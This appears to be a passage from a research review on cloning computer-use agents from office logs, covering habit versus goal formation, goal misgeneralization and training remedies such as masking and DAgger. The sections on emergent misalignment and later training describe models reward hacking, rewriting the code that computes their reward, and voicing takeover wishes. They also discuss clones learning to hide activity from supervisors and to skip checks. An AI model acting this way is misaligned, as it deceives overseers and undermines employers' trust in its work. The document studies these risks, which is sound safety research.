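Nobody appears to have compared an agent trained on people who knew they were being recorded with one trained on people who didn't. The claim that monitoring people changes the behavior of agents cloned from them is therefore an inference. *Who Is in the Room?* warns that models trained on recorded hospital care may learn a performance instead of ordinary practice, but it does not test this. The inference seems reasonable, since chess networks and robots trained to imitate people do pick up those people's habits.

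Monitoring doesn't necessarily make the agent worse. If clinicians clean their hands two and a half times as often when someone is watching, a hospital would presumably prefer an agent that learned from the clinicians who were watched. The same goes for an office worker who reads the contract before approving an invoice only because the recorder is on. Monitoring does harm when people do things for the recorder that don't help the work, as Salomons did with the mouse.

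People may also soon stop noticing a recorder that runs quietly for months. Siegel and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for this. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it gave none, and a recorder that only collects training data gives none. However, all 11 of the samples without feedback came from laboratories. Northover (2014) ran four experiments on whether cues of being watched affect people's moral judgments and found no effect, but a cue in a short experiment is a poor proxy for a recorder that people know is there.

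Some evidence suggests that people do not get used to monitoring. If they did, we would expect it to have less effect in workplaces, where it lasts months or years, than in brief laboratory sessions. But Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in the laboratory. This comparison is also imperfect, because monitoring at work can affect pay and because stress is not the same as changed behavior. A company with a long-running log could test this more directly by checking whether the same employees' habits change over their first months of being recorded.

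If people forget about the recorder, they will probably also forget to pause it. The log would be more representative but would also contain more of the private material that the pause button was meant to keep out.

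## What goals and habits a cloned agent may acquire

Suppose an agent cloned from an office log approves invoices without opening the contract, as most of the staff did. It may have learned to click "Approve" whenever an invoice appears, it may be working toward an empty queue, or it may be predicting what an employee would do next. All three explanations predict the same clicks on ordinary invoices, but when something in the office changes, the agent's behavior will depend on which one is true.

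### Habits, goals and predictions

Psychologists call an action a habit if a familiar cue triggers it regardless of the result's current value, and goal-directed if it depends on the expected result. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the standard experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then makes the food worthless. After moderate training the rat presses less, but after extensive training it keeps pressing. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes another test, in which the response that used to earn a reward now prevents it. A habit should mostly persist in both tests.

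An agent has a represented goal if it contains a description of an outcome and changes its actions as needed to bring that outcome about. A cloned agent might instead infer what the employee is trying to do and use that to predict what the employee would click. The training loss depends only on the click, so a network could lower it either way.

An agent might learn from the log to file a daily sales report. One morning, a software update moves the "Submit" button to the top of the page and puts "Discard" in its old place. On another morning, head office announces that it no longer needs the report.

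| What the agent learned | When the button moves | When nobody needs the report |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to the button's position | Clicks "Discard" | Files it anyway |
| A habit tied to the word "Submit" | Clicks "Submit" | Files it anyway |
| The goal of getting the report filed | Finds "Submit" | Files it anyway |
| The goal of keeping head office informed | Finds "Submit" | Stops |
| A prediction of what the employee would do | Finds "Submit", perhaps after a slip that an employee would make | Stops if it expects the employee to have read the announcement |

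Moving the button reveals only the crudest habit. To tell a habit tied to the word apart from a goal, a tester could remove the button and leave email as the only way to file. Canceling the report helps distinguish the two goals, but an agent that files it anyway could have either a habit or the narrower goal.

It could also have missed the announcement. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in research on people. Earlier experimenters had let volunteers eat one food until they were full, and then counted anyone who kept pressing a key for that food as acting from habit. But some volunteers may have wanted the food for later. The 2026 study instead made one outcome cost participants money. Most of its 107 students behaved in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three, and habit-like pressing was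 more likely among students who had misunderstood the change.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of the experiment for AI agents, though they have not run it. Two identical copies of an agent would train on responses that earn rewards, one briefly and the other at length. The experimenter would then make a reward worthless and test both copies without feedback, so that they couldn't learn from the test. If only the heavily trained copy kept responding, that would suggest that it had formed a habit. They warn that behavior alone is weak evidence, because a network can solve a simple task in many ways, so they would also try switching off the part of the network that links cues to responses.

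The design needs a change to work on a purely cloned agent, because such an agent has never earned a reward that an experimenter could take away. The experimenter would instead have to show on the screen, or state in the instructions, that the outcome is now worthless, and then check that the agent had registered this.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test similar to the moved-button test. GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, crossed a grid one square at a time toward a marked goal. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance, as we would expect if it was using the goal's position rather than a memorized layout.

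The researchers then put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the key in 67 percent of runs. The same agent can therefore look goal-directed in one test and cue-driven in another. It got its goal from its instructions rather than from a log, so the experiment shows more about how to test for goals than about what cloning produces.

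### Several goals behind the same clicks

Developers can't always settle the matter by working out what the recorded people wanted. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this by asking two readers to describe a recorded person's assigned task from the screens and actions alone. Their descriptions matched the real task 80 percent of the time on websites and 76 percent on Android phones. The AI models of the time did worse. Current models are much stronger, but they still can't recover a goal that left no trace on the screens.

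In one Android recording, the task was to turn on the WiFi, but it was already on. The person opened the settings and stopped, so the two readers inferring the task from the recording reasonably concluded that it was to show the WiFi settings. Across the Android recordings, the readers agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, much more often than they agreed with the real task. Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right goal. Each recording also contained only one task, completed successfully, which made the goal easier to infer than in a passive log, where many tasks run together.

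An invented example shows why a larger log may not help. An employee processes expense claims and might care about any of three things. The table shows what the employee would do 90 percent of the time in each case.

| Situation | Speed | Accuracy | Looking busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim, more waiting | Submit, open the next | Submit, open the next | Submit, open the next |
| Total doesn't match the receipt | Submit, open the next | Correct the total | Submit, open the next |
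| No claims left | Close the program | Close the program | Reopen a finished claim |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal after an action is proportional to its probability before the action times the chance of the action under that goal. If the three goals start out equally likely, they remain equally likely after 10,000 ordinary claims, because each claim multiplies all three probabilities by the same 0.9.

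The employee's behavior on a slow afternoon could give us more evidence. Suppose the three goals seem equally likely at first, and the employee runs out of claims and reopens a finished one. If an employee who wanted to look busy would do this 90 percent of the time, and one who cared about speed or accuracy only 5 percent of the time, the probability that the goal is to look busy rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 90 percent. But perhaps an accurate employee with a poor memory would reopen finished claims 45 percent of the time, to check that the receipts were attached. If the accurate employee is like that, the probability is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.45), or 64 percent. The conclusion depends on how forgetful we think the employee is, which we would have to infer from the same log.

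Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias. Even a perfect log reveals only the policy π, and every pair with p(R) = π explains it equally well. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that makes it fit. The possible explanations include these:

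- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The person values exactly the actions in the log and chooses them perfectly.
- The person dislikes exactly those actions and always chooses the worst one available.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule these out if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Each one takes only a few more lines than π itself, which makes it about as short as any explanation can be. A realistic account of an employee who wants accurate books but hurries before lunch is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of each bias.

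Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse both the sign of the reward function and the planner, we get an explanation of the same behavior with nearly the same length, in which the employee wants inaccurate books but consistently fails to produce them.

The proof assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the realistic account is longer. People also infer one another's goals every day with fair success, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions about what others usually want and how they usually go wrong. An agent built on a language model has probably absorbed many of these assumptions from text, so it may settle on a sensible goal more often than the theorem would lead one to expect. That goal would then come partly from the earlier training, not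 entirely from the log.

Cloning doesn't require the network to adopt any particular goal. Which goal it adopts, if any, matters only in situations the log doesn't cover. If a new version of an expense program adds a "Submit all" button, an agent that had learned to value speed would press it, while one that had learned to value accuracy or looking busy would not. The developer can't tell which of these agents they have from clicks recorded before the update.

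### LongNAP and the prediction of routines

Shaikh and colleagues presented LongNAP, which predicts people's next actions, in March 2026. They trained it on about 1,800 hours of phone data from 20 people, which NAPsack had labeled. LongNAP uses a person's last 16 actions to predict the next eight, which cover roughly two minutes.

LongNAP first writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing and uses it to search a memory of earlier notes about the same person. It then revises its reasoning using what it finds and predicts eight actions. In training, it makes four attempts at each prediction. Another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches what the person did, and this score is the reward for reinforcement learning. LongNAP saves the reasoning from the best attempt in the memory.

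The researchers trained a separate LongNAP model for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. The average score was 0.38. The same base model scored 0.21 after ordinary supervised training on the same actions, the closest comparison to cloning. The best version of Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had no such training, scored 0.27. Only 17.1 percent of LongNAP's predicted sequences scored 0.5 or more, the level at which the predicted and real sequences share the same main activities but may differ in details or order. Among its highest-confidence predictions, 25.9 percent reached that level.

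These numbers seem low, but a phone user can do thousands of different things next. Some people were much easier to predict than others. For one person, who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, simple supervised training did nearly as well as LongNAP.

LongNAP predicts a person's routines but doesn't pursue them as goals. It never operates the phone, and its reward depends only on whether its prediction matched what the person did. If it correctly predicts that someone will snooze the alarm a fourth time, it scores well even if the person later regrets it. One of its example notes describes a user who procrastinates heavily on writing papers. That note helps predict the user's behavior, but nobody would want an assistant to adopt procrastination as a goal.

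Such predictions are easy to turn into actions, however. Shaikh and colleagues released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an existing computer-use agent to carry out. They acknowledge that a habitual procrastinator may not want this help. They also released a version of LongNAP that trains continuously on new activity. If someone combined the two, the log would include the assistant's own actions, and some predictions might come true only because the assistant had acted on them. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a predictor could reinforce a routine without having a goal of its own.

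### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Research on reinforcement learning shows that agents can learn goals their developers did not intend. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization as competently pursuing an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. Competence distinguishes it from simple failure, such as being unable to find the "Submit" button. An agent that quickly and skillfully submits every claim, including the fraudulent ones, has probably learned the wrong goal.

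*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested for this in small simulated games. In one, a mouse collects keys that open chests. No more than three chests are within reach in the test levels, so a fourth key is useless, but a mouse that has learned to value keys will collect it anyway. The study also measured progress toward these substitute goals, but didn't use that measure in training. Agents that did badly on the true goal could generally still pursue the substitute. They had been rewarded for the true goal in training, so a correct reward isn't enough to prevent the problem if training rarely includes situations where the two goals require different actions.

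In an office log, emptying the approvals queue and paying the right suppliers go together almost every day, so an agent cloned from that log and then trained by reinforcement could come to pursue either. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studied multi-stage training. It tested agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, to see how far a developer could predict an agent's behavior from its training history. Its results are at best a rough guide to cloned agents, because every stage was reinforcement learning in simple environments, with no initial training on recordings of people.

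### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one bad habit can also change seemingly unrelated behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests that an assistant had answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed a wish to take over the world. They named this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the rate of misalignment was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen for their interesting results, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. In the control experiments, as summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes.

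*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), is closer to office work. Its training examples show reward hacking, which means satisfying the rule that scores a task without doing the task properly. The tasks were harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the result as misalignment without harmful content in the training data, and say it was stronger in larger models and weak or absent in two smaller ones, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. An employee who jiggles the mouse to raise an activity score is also hacking a reward, so a log could in principle contain similar examples.

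Later work has found these effects, but not consistently across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. Their score is how much worse a model's behavior became, as a share of how much worse it could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means as bad as possible. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero. Ministral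 also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect poorer skills.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. Differences in model size and data may explain the apparent conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code. Most of the 13 datasets also had nothing to do with code, and some of those strongly affected small models. The type of data probably matters at least as much as model size.

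*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 questions per subject. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which matters for office logs because most of their faults are subtle.

The format of the data also makes a large difference. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote some datasets so that the same content appeared as code instead of advice, or the reverse. The code versions reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. They also measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and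 harm.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the model before fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once.

### How office logs differ from these datasets

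Researchers wrote or selected these training examples to make the bad behavior consistent. An office log might also contain 6,000 skipped checks, but among 600,000 ordinary actions. A network trained on the whole log would probably be much less likely to learn misconduct as a general rule.

The bad behavior is also easier to see in the research datasets than in logs of computer use. Insecure code and wrong medical advice contain the errors themselves, but when an employee skips a check, the log records only the next click, which would be the same if the employee had checked by eye. The research examples also show an assistant harming the person who asked for help, while an employee in a log usually isn't addressing anyone.

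Li and colleagues' results suggest that training on recorded clicks, which look even less like conversation than code does, would have little effect on how an agent answers general questions. It might have more effect on related office tasks. An agent that learned to skip contract checks might also skip timesheet checks, and a tester who only asked it about power and violence would miss this.

Developers can make a log resemble the research datasets more closely by adding a written reason for each action. The teaching control in the insecure-code experiment suggests that the apparent reason for an action affects how broadly a model generalizes from it. Labeling models tend to write respectable reasons, which might limit how broadly an agent generalizes from improper actions. But the agent would also be trained to give respectable reasons for those actions, which is itself a fault. None of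 these experiments tested improper actions paired with respectable reasons written by a labeling model.

### Is imitation safer than reinforcement learning?

The main safety argument for cloning is that it gives the agent no score to exploit. An agent trained by trial and error to raise a flawed score may find ways to do so that no person would think of. A clone doesn't explore in training, and if it learns well, it should act much as people do. People seldom delete a company's records or empty its bank account, so a good clone should seldom do these things either.

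The earlier guarantee for cloning with log loss helps to show how far this argument goes. D in that guarantee measures the distance between the agent's runs and the person's. If people do a particular thing in a fraction p of tasks and the agent does it in a fraction q, then

√q ≤ √p + D

Suppose D is 0.1. If people skip a check in 20 percent of tasks, the agent will skip it in at most 30 percent, which is a useful limit. But if people do something disastrous in one task in a million, the limit for the agent is about one task in a hundred. The agent may well do far better than that, but a developer would need very accurate cloning for the guarantee to rule out rare disasters. The guarantee also covers only tasks like the recorded ones.

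The argument is weaker still for ordinary misconduct, because people engage in it. Employees backdate forms, claim credit for colleagues' work and delete embarrassing messages before an audit. A clone learns these actions too, and it may also learn when people do them. If employees close personal windows whenever a manager joins a call, a clone could learn to hide what it is doing when a supervisor appears, even if it has nothing to hide. People who know they are being recorded probably do the worst of these things where they aren't recorded, so the logs contain fewer examples of misconduct but still include the milder ones.

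An agent trained to imitate people could still acquire goals. To predict what employees will do over long tasks, it may do best to represent what they are trying to achieve. The cloning objective would not prevent the agent from using that representation to choose its own actions in unfamiliar situations.

Later training can then strengthen what cloning put there. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the agent pays a penalty for moving away from its starting policy π. If a stands for a way of doing the whole task and r(a) for its score, the best policy under this penalty is

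π′(a) ∝ π(a) exp(r(a)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a cloned agent skips a check in 20 percent of tasks. Skipping scores 1.0 because it is quicker, checking scores 0.9, and β is 0.05. The odds of skipping go up by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the agent ends up skipping the check in 65 percent of tasks. The same calculation works in reverse if the score favors checking.

Some experiments suggest that this kind of strengthening can spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in an environment with an exploitable score. Models that learned to exploit the score became more misaligned on other tests. Fixing the environment reduced the misalignment, and so did inoculation prompting, which presents the exploit as permitted during training. Schulz and Scheuber describe an earlier study in which models trained on a series of tasks with exploitable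 rewards later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward, rarely but measurably. The experiments support the claim about later training but not the claim that human recordings supplied the first examples, because these models did not start from office logs.

Cloning alone is probably less likely to produce bizarre or catastrophic actions than reinforcement learning against a flawed score. It offers much less protection against the minor rule-breaking that is already common in offices. Few developers stop at cloning, so this comparison matters less in practice than whether the score used in later training penalizes the habits that cloning introduced.

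### Candidate habits and their evidence

The table grades the evidence for the habits that seem most likely to come from passive logs. "Measured" means that experimenters observed the habit in policies cloned from recordings. "Supported by analogy" means that they observed the same mechanism producing a different behavior. "Conjectural" means that the case rests mainly on reasoning. None of the measurements comes from an agent cloned from office logs.

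| Candidate habit | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing by default, by repeating the last action | Measured | Game agents cloned from keyboard and mouse play got stuck in loops, and cloned cars failed to set off again after stopping. |
| Continuing by default, by finishing a task that has become pointless | Conjectural | Logs probably contain few examples of people abandoning a task for this reason. Tests of blind goal pursuit can reveal the behavior but don't identify cloning as its cause. |
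| Acting without a missing approval | Supported by analogy | Robots cloned from operators who already knew where a block was chose an arm at about chance and reached anyway. |
| Skipping checks | Supported by analogy | Chess networks learned habits typical of players at one skill level, and a cloned robot reproduced most of the extra distance in its demonstrators' detours. |
| Appearing active | Conjectural | One freelancer described moving the mouse to satisfy tracking software, but there is no sign that anyone trained an agent on those recordings. |

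## Training methods that correct the faults of cloning

Developers can prevent or weaken these habits by cleaning the recordings, changing what the network sees, collecting new data from the agent's own runs, scoring those runs, or labeling the examples so that the agent treats good and bad ones differently. Each method helps with only some faults, and many need something that a passive log doesn't supply, such as an expert who can answer questions.

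### Filtering and masking

The simplest remedy is to delete bad examples, or to count them for less, as the developers of *Game-TARS* did with repeated actions. But deleting a mistake also deletes the situation that the person then recovered from. Masking avoids this by keeping the mistake in the network's input and leaving it out of the loss. Each action gets a mask mₜ of 1 or 0, and the loss becomes

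L = −Σ mₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) / Σ mₜ

where hₜ is everything the agent could see up to that point, including earlier actions. If an employee types 47, presses Backspace and types 6, the mask is 0 for the 7 and 1 for the other keys. The network never trains on typing the 7, but it does train on pressing Backspace after one. OpenCUA treats the steps that its reflector judges faulty in much the same way.

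Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, apply masking to agents that serve simulated customers by calling software tools instead of clicking. A stronger AI model supplies the demonstrations. An action counts toward the loss only if it passes four tests:

- The whole run succeeded.
- The required steps happened in the right order.
- The software accepted the action.
- Any identifier in the action, such as an order number, had already appeared where the agent could see it.

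A rejected action stays in the input with its error message. In one run, the agent looks up a customer by email and the software returns "user not found". The agent then asks for a name and ZIP code and uses them to find the account. The agent is trained to produce the question and the second lookup, but not the failed lookup.

The visibility test deals with one kind of hidden context. A similar test on the expense log would exclude the taxi fare that an employee read off a paper receipt, so the agent would no longer be trained to make up plausible fares. It would keep a click on "Begin payment" after a phone call, because the click contains no identifier to trace.

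The ordering test could filter out some approvals made without a check. If a rule required the contract to be open before an approval, the mask would drop every approval that broke the rule. In an office where 80 percent of staff skip the check, that would discard 80 percent of the approvals, which may be worthwhile. The rule would also drop approvals by staff who had checked a paper copy.

Masking can't supply examples that the data lacks. Of 34,772 usable runs in one pool, only 10 percent contained a good decision after a real error. Hu, Wen and colleagues therefore had AI models generate and carry out new tasks that required lookups, clarifications and recoveries from errors. The table shows how the complete recipe affected the performance of five open models on a benchmark of multi-step customer service and on simple requests that need a single tool call.

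| Model size (billions of parameters) | Customer service, before | Customer service, after | Single-call requests, before | Single-call requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 23% | 38% | 64% | 53% |
| 4 | 19% | 69% | 77% | 68% |
| 8 | 25% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 14 | 25% | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| 30 | 28% | 84% | 83% | 70% |

Masking accounts for only a small part of these large gains in customer service. With the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing a looser mask based on success with the researchers' own raised the average over three benchmarks from 65.2 to 68.0 percent. They ran each version once, and a single airline task can move that average by more than half a point. Giving every run equal weight, so that long conversations no longer dominated the loss, helped more and added 8.0 points.

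### Changing what the network sees

Some remedies for causal confusion withhold the misleading input from the network. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a method from self-driving research called history dropout, in which the developer removes the car's past positions from half of the training examples. In those examples, the network can't work out its last action and repeat it, so it has to use information about the road instead.

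This adds almost no overhead, but the network can still learn separate rules for examples with and without a history. In use, the history is available, so the network can apply the rule that relies on it. De Haan and colleagues tested a version that hides random inputs during training and supplies all of them afterward. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but on only one of the three Atari games.

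Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, add a penalty to the loss instead. The penalty grows when the network's internal summary of its input contains information about the previous action beyond what the current action already reveals. For example, among frames in which a driver is braking, the summary should not reveal whether the driver was already braking a moment earlier. Seo and colleagues report that the method worked significantly better than earlier ones on standard test datasets. It needs no expert and no practice in the environment, so a developer could try it on a passive log.

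But history is often useful. As *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) points out, the current screen doesn't show the full state of a computer, so developers usually give computer-use agents the full history of screens and actions. In the earlier invoice example, a longer history showed some of the approvals. History dropout would teach the agent to act without that evidence, and a leakage penalty might also remove some of it.

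Work on robots suggests ways to keep the history while discouraging copying. *BPP* (2026) found that policies with a long history did much worse when trained to predict short sequences of actions. A policy trained to predict 50 actions did significantly better than one trained to predict 10, even when it carried out only 10 before predicting again.

This is probably because copying the last action is a poor way to predict actions far ahead. Suppose each frame in a log has a 95 percent chance of repeating the action before it, and people never return to an action after leaving it. Repeating the last action then predicts the next frame correctly 95 percent of the time, but on average it predicts only 76 percent of the next 10 frames and 35 percent of the next 50. To do better, the network has to learn what makes people change what they are doing.

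*BPP* gives the policy only a few key frames from the past. An office agent might keep the screen with the approval email and drop the hundreds of frames in which someone was scrolling. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to Seo and colleagues, training the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones. This is meant to preserve real connections between past and future actions that training would otherwise lose. Each approach could suit different tasks, so less information about the past may not always be better.

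People can also point out which parts of the scene matter. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers attach small printed markers to the relevant objects and describe aloud what they are doing as they guide a robot arm. During training, the software blacks out everything except the objects the teacher marked or mentioned. A second network then learns to extract the same information from the full image, so the robot needs no markers or descriptions after training.

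In a user study, ten people taught the robot to pick up a cup and place it under a coffee machine. They had five minutes with markers and speech, and five minutes without. People gave about 9 demonstrations instead of 11 when using markers, because the markers took time to place, but the robot succeeded more than 77 percent of the time after the marked demonstrations and about 40 percent of the time after the unmarked ones. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the objects, with three training runs of each method, and eight of the ten people had dealt with robots before.

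An office version might ask employees to circle the receipt total or say "checking the date" as they work. This would be reasonable for a commissioned demonstration but tiresome for people doing their jobs all day. The method would also miss clues that are part of the marked object. If an employee marks the "Submit" button, the image still shows it turning blue under the pointer.

### Labeling the agent's own screens

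DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the standard remedy for compounding errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Start with a policy, usually one cloned from the expert's recordings.
2. Run it on new tasks. At each step, let the expert act with probability β and the agent act otherwise.
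3. On every screen reached, record what the expert would do there, even if the agent's own choice is the one carried out.
4. Add these pairs to the training data and train the policy again on everything collected so far.
5. Lower β toward zero and repeat.

The labels cover the agent's own mistakes, so it can learn how to recover from them. Over T steps, the extra loss is at most about uεT, compared with εT² for cloning, where ε is now the agent's error rate on screens that its own work produces and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss. With a 1 percent error rate, 200 steps and u = 5, the new bound is 10, while the bound for cloning allows the maximum possible loss of 200.

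*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from the choice of situations or simply from more labels. It used 511 test scenes to compare policies for a robot that retrieves objects from clutter, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Where the expert's labels come from | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
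| The expert's own runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| The expert's own runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| The robot's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| The expert's runs, then three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labeling the robot's runs with the original number of labels helped more than labeling the expert's runs with over four times as many. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round. The second and third rounds added about two points each, which could be due to chance.

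Li, Qiang and colleagues used DAgger to train small language models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3 percent and their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8 percent. The best alternative method, which also trained on the agent's own runs, reached 23.4 and 26.2 percent. Cloning and reinforcement learning did worse than that. On a smaller set of 100 problems, DAgger beat the best alternative by only one problem with the smaller model and three with the larger.

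An AI expert can label every step of thousands of runs, but this would be slow for employees. At five seconds per screen, a person would need 69 hours per round to label 1,000 runs of 50 steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the expert take over partway through the agent's run and finish the task. This would probably suit people better than judging isolated screens, and the developer can check whether the task succeeded. However, the screens after the handover result from the expert's actions, not the agent's, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

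*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for treating the expert's labels as always correct. If 80 percent of staff approve invoices without opening the contract, about 80 percent of their labels will train the agent to do the same.

Whether DAgger corrects the problem of hidden context depends on who does the labeling. A clerk who took the manager's phone call will label the invoice "Begin payment", and the agent will learn no more than it did from the log. A colleague who sees only the agent's screen doesn't know about the call, so the sensible label is to look for an approval or ask for one. Developers who use DAgger on office tasks should therefore probably show labelers only what the agent can see.

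### Targeted interventions

De Haan and colleagues address causal confusion by switching off inputs to find out which ones the agent should use. They first train a single network to work with any combination of inputs. Each training example comes with a random list G that marks each input 1 or 0. The network receives the list, the inputs marked 1, and blanks in place of the rest.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible lists, far too many to try. In the version that needs no expert, the researchers run the policy with one list, record the total score for the run, and repeat with others. They then fit a weight w to each input according to how much the score rises when it is switched on, and choose new lists with probability

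p(G) ∝ exp(w · G)

If runs that use the previous action score lower than runs without it, its weight becomes negative and the search switches it off more often. At the end, the researchers keep the most probable list.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct causes within tens of runs. On Pong and UpNDown, its policies performed as well as policies that had never received the misleading digit. On Enduro, it closed part of the performance gap.

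The other version asks an expert what to do in the states where different lists lead to the most disagreement. On MountainCar and Hopper, it beat DAgger while asking far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach a similar score on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert doesn't always mean scoring well.

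The method needs inputs that it can switch off separately. In the MountainCar experiment, mixing the inputs so that each number carried part of every input made the results worse. A screenshot has the same problem, since no single pixel stands for "the button is blue". An accessibility tree already lists the screen elements separately, but there may be hundreds, and their effects may not simply add up as the formula assumes.

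A developer of office agents would also have to choose the score carefully. The version without an expert keeps whichever inputs raise the score, and these may not be the ones a careful employee uses. If the score counts only completed approvals, the search may well discard the contract as an input.

### Looking up and asking for missing facts

None of these methods can reveal an approval that exists only in a manager's memory. The agent has to ask for it, and it will learn to do so only if its training includes examples of seeking missing information. The robot whose operators had to search for the block learned to search too. *Trajectory2Gym* creates tasks in which the customer leaves out information the agent needs, so the correct run includes a lookup or a question.

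A developer using passive logs could keep more of the recordings in which new employees look things up, and replace some of the unexplained decisions with demonstrations of someone asking for information. The agent also needs a way to get answers. For example, a manager who approves invoices by phone would have to start answering the agent's messages or write the approvals down.

Agents can also learn to ask too much. In *Trajectory2Gym*, success on single-call requests fell by 6 to 13 points for four of the five models. Hu, Wen and colleagues suspect that the trained models had started gathering information when they should have acted at once.

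An agent should ask a question when the chance of a mistake times the cost of that mistake exceeds the cost of asking. If a question takes $2 worth of a manager's time and recovering a wrong payment costs $100, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2 percent. It would never ask whether to use the menu or the keyboard shortcut, because neither choice costs anything. A log records how often people chose each action but not what the wrong choice would have cost, so the developer has to supply the costs.

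### Reinforcement learning after cloning

Reinforcement learning lets the agent see the results of its own actions. It addresses compounding errors because the agent trains on screens it reached itself. It also discourages stalling, since an agent that keeps repeating its last action doesn't finish the task.

*COMPUTERRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured each training stage on OSWorld. Its cloning data consisted of more than 180,000 steps from successful runs by AI models, not people. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, and a program written for that task checks the result. Actions from runs that score better than the others become more likely.

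| Stage | All tasks | Workflow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| After cloning | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| After cloning its own successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| After more reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 27.2% |

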